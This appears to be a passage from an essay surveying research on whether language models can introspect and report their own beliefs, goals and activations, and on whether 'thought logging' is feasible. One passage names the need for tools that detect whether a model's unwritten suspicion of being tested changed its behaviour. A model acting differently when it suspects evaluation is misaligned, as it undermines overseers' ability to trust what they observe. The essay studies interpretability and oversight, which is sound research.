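Lindsey also looked for this ability without training the models to report. He added the activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, which it sometimes did. Singh and colleagues could not test the same Claude model, so they repeated the experiment on openly available ones and added a control in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected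 thought in the control too. Even when the models could also answer "manipulated prompt", they couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts, so their reports may have reflected only that something was unusual.

Other tests of privileged access have given conflicting results. Naphade and colleagues found that untrained models, on average, predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. According to the paper, a model may also predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ, for example in their training data.

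Karvonen and colleagues, who found no privileged access when they compared two models, also compared their trained models with Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. Opus predicted how edits to a prompt would change the trained models' behaviour about as well as the trained models themselves did. Training on free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak AI models predict the trained model's behaviour, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

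This result is surprising given what Li and colleagues found, because both groups used Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The results may differ because the groups asked different kinds of questions. To predict what happens without a hint, as in Li and colleagues' study, a model can answer the multiple-choice question again internally, and Qwen is better than Llama at finding Qwen's answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked about edits to ordinary conversations with long responses, and a model can't easily work out the answers to those questions in one pass. This explanation is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

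In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### States that nobody can label

Self-report training needs correct answers to learn from, and these limit what it can teach:

| What the model reports | Source of the correct answer | What it would add to a thought log |
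|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to | Texts that activate the feature | A concept, but no attitude |
| The effect of replacing an activation | Running the model with the replacement | Part of a mechanism |
| The effect of removing a hint | Asking again without the hint | An influence on the answer |
| The weight of an attribute | Many choices between two options | A standing preference |
| A broken rule | Presumably a record of the task | An action |

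None of these labels is an occurrent belief, goal or credence. Some are also imprecise. Li and colleagues found that their explainer's descriptions predicted features slightly better than the reference descriptions it had learned from, and they attribute this to errors in the references.

Beliefs are easiest to label in artificial settings. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Using probes, the researchers could determine from the network's activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that fit a white piece being on that square.

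The same labels could train a system to report "there is a black piece on e4". But the labels describe the actual board, and a thought log should describe the board as the network represents it. If the network misrepresented a position, a system trained only on labels from the actual board might report the real position instead of the network's mistaken version. Editing the network's activations could provide training examples in which the two differ. If an edit made the network represent a black piece on e4 as white, the accurate report would be that e4 holds a white piece. This is an inference from the probe experiment, which did not involve training a system to report anything.

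Goals and credences are harder to probe. Chalmers doesn't see an obvious way to extend probes to them without independent information about a system's goals and probabilities. Some programs compute a number that can serve as a label, such as a game-playing program's estimate of its chance of winning. The model that recommended the 9:10 train has no such number for the risk of a delay, and asking it for one would only produce another report that needs checking.

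Researchers can also give a model a known attitude and train it to report that attitude, hoping the training carries over to attitudes the model acquired in other ways. Plunkett and colleagues found that it did, but they could tell only because preferences show up in choices. If a model suspected that a patient was a child but the suspicion didn't affect the dose, nobody could check whether the training had carried over to that suspicion.

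Karvonen and colleagues similarly argue that people most need tools that read activations for questions no other method can answer, such as whether a model's unwritten suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. They suggest testing the tools on questions of the same form with known answers. Good results would increase trust in the tools' answers that can't be checked, although those cases might differ in ways that matter.

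### Whether there is one correct log

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a talk abstract, objects to thought logging on the grounds that even perfect measurements might not determine what a system believes and wants. It draws on the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, who held that we attribute attitudes to someone by finding the interpretation that makes the best sense of them. Several incompatible interpretations may do this equally well, and the log would then depend on which one the interpreter chose.

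In the train example, suppose waiting half an hour has a penalty of 5, and the model recommends the 9:10 whenever the expected penalty for missing the meeting is higher than 5. One log might record a one-in-three chance of delay and a penalty of 30 for missing the meeting, while another records a one-in-ten chance and a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 10 in both, so a reader could predict the recommendation from either log.

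More questions would separate these two. If the user said the 9:40 is late half the time, the expected costs would become 15 and 50, and the logs would lead to different predictions for anyone whose waiting cost was between those figures. A probe might also help if it could find the estimate of delay in the activations. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that some rival interpretations might fit the results of every such test. It concludes that supporters of thought logging need stricter constraints on interpretation or a different theory of attitudes. Chalmers, who judges a state by its causes and effects, accepts that no complete theory exists.

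This problem could be hard to notice in self-report training. The labels would follow one interpretation, and a model could learn to give answers that consistently fit it on new questions. The results would look accurate even if another set of labels were equally justified.

A log can also be correct without showing how a system works. Lucius Bushnaq objected that a log could list the same belief for a network that has stored *p or q* and one that derives it from *p*. A log entry for the judgement that 36 + 59 is 95 wouldn't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku had combined an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

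Chalmers suggests it would help to add reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and mechanism logging, which would record the internal processes responsible. Reports on replaced activations already provide some of this information. Changing the activations that carry *p* should affect the answer about *p or q* in the network that derives it, but not in the one that looks it up. The objection therefore applies to a log that records only attitudes, not to self-report training in general.

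### Whether this is the thought-logging problem again

Chalmers is largely right that self-report training has the same problem, because no experiment so far has provided labels for the full range of attitudes in a log.

But training reduces how much researchers have to measure. A model trained to describe a small share of its features could describe many others, and one trained to report some preferences became better at reporting different ones. Guo and colleagues showed that the training labels can be slightly out of date. If researchers could reliably measure a few hundred goals or credences, training might enable a model to report many more. This is an inference from results on simpler states, and researchers would still have to measure the first few hundred.

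His other claim, that chains of thought would have no special part in the solution, also holds up fairly well. The explainers in Li and colleagues' experiments learned to answer without writing a chain of thought, and so did the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained. Chains of thought can still be useful as training material, as they were for Activation Oracles, where they served only as a source of questions.

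Language models already have words for cities, delays and preferences, and Chalmers thinks these words arguably inherit their ordinary meanings. Li and colleagues inserted features into the prompt of a Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained to explain them, and asked it to define them. The best of five attempts scored 40.1, while the trained version scored 76.2 on the same scale. The model could therefore put some of its activations into words before the training, which improved this ability.

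A chess or driving network has not learned language, so it would need an added language component and a way to convert its activations into a form that component can use. Qwen3-8B needed such a conversion to explain Llama's activations, and its descriptions of whole activations were worse than copying the nearest training description, even though both models had learned from text. The gap between the explaining model and the network would probably be wider if the network had learned only from chess positions or video.

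The wording of the reports used for training would also have to come from measurements of the system. Training on remarks by human players would teach it to give human reasons, as with the Frogger explanations. For a driving network, developers could run the car in a simulator, replace the activations for a red light with those for a green one, and record whether the car still brakes. If it doesn't, they could train the language component to report "the car would not have braked if the light had been green". Such reports would describe the network's own behaviour, but each new kind of state would need its own measurements.

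Some internal states might not be expressible in words. Chalmers allows for propositions that no human language can express. Recording these in a log would require new notation. The chess concepts that researchers found in AlphaZero may be a mild case, since grandmasters learned to use them from example positions rather than descriptions.
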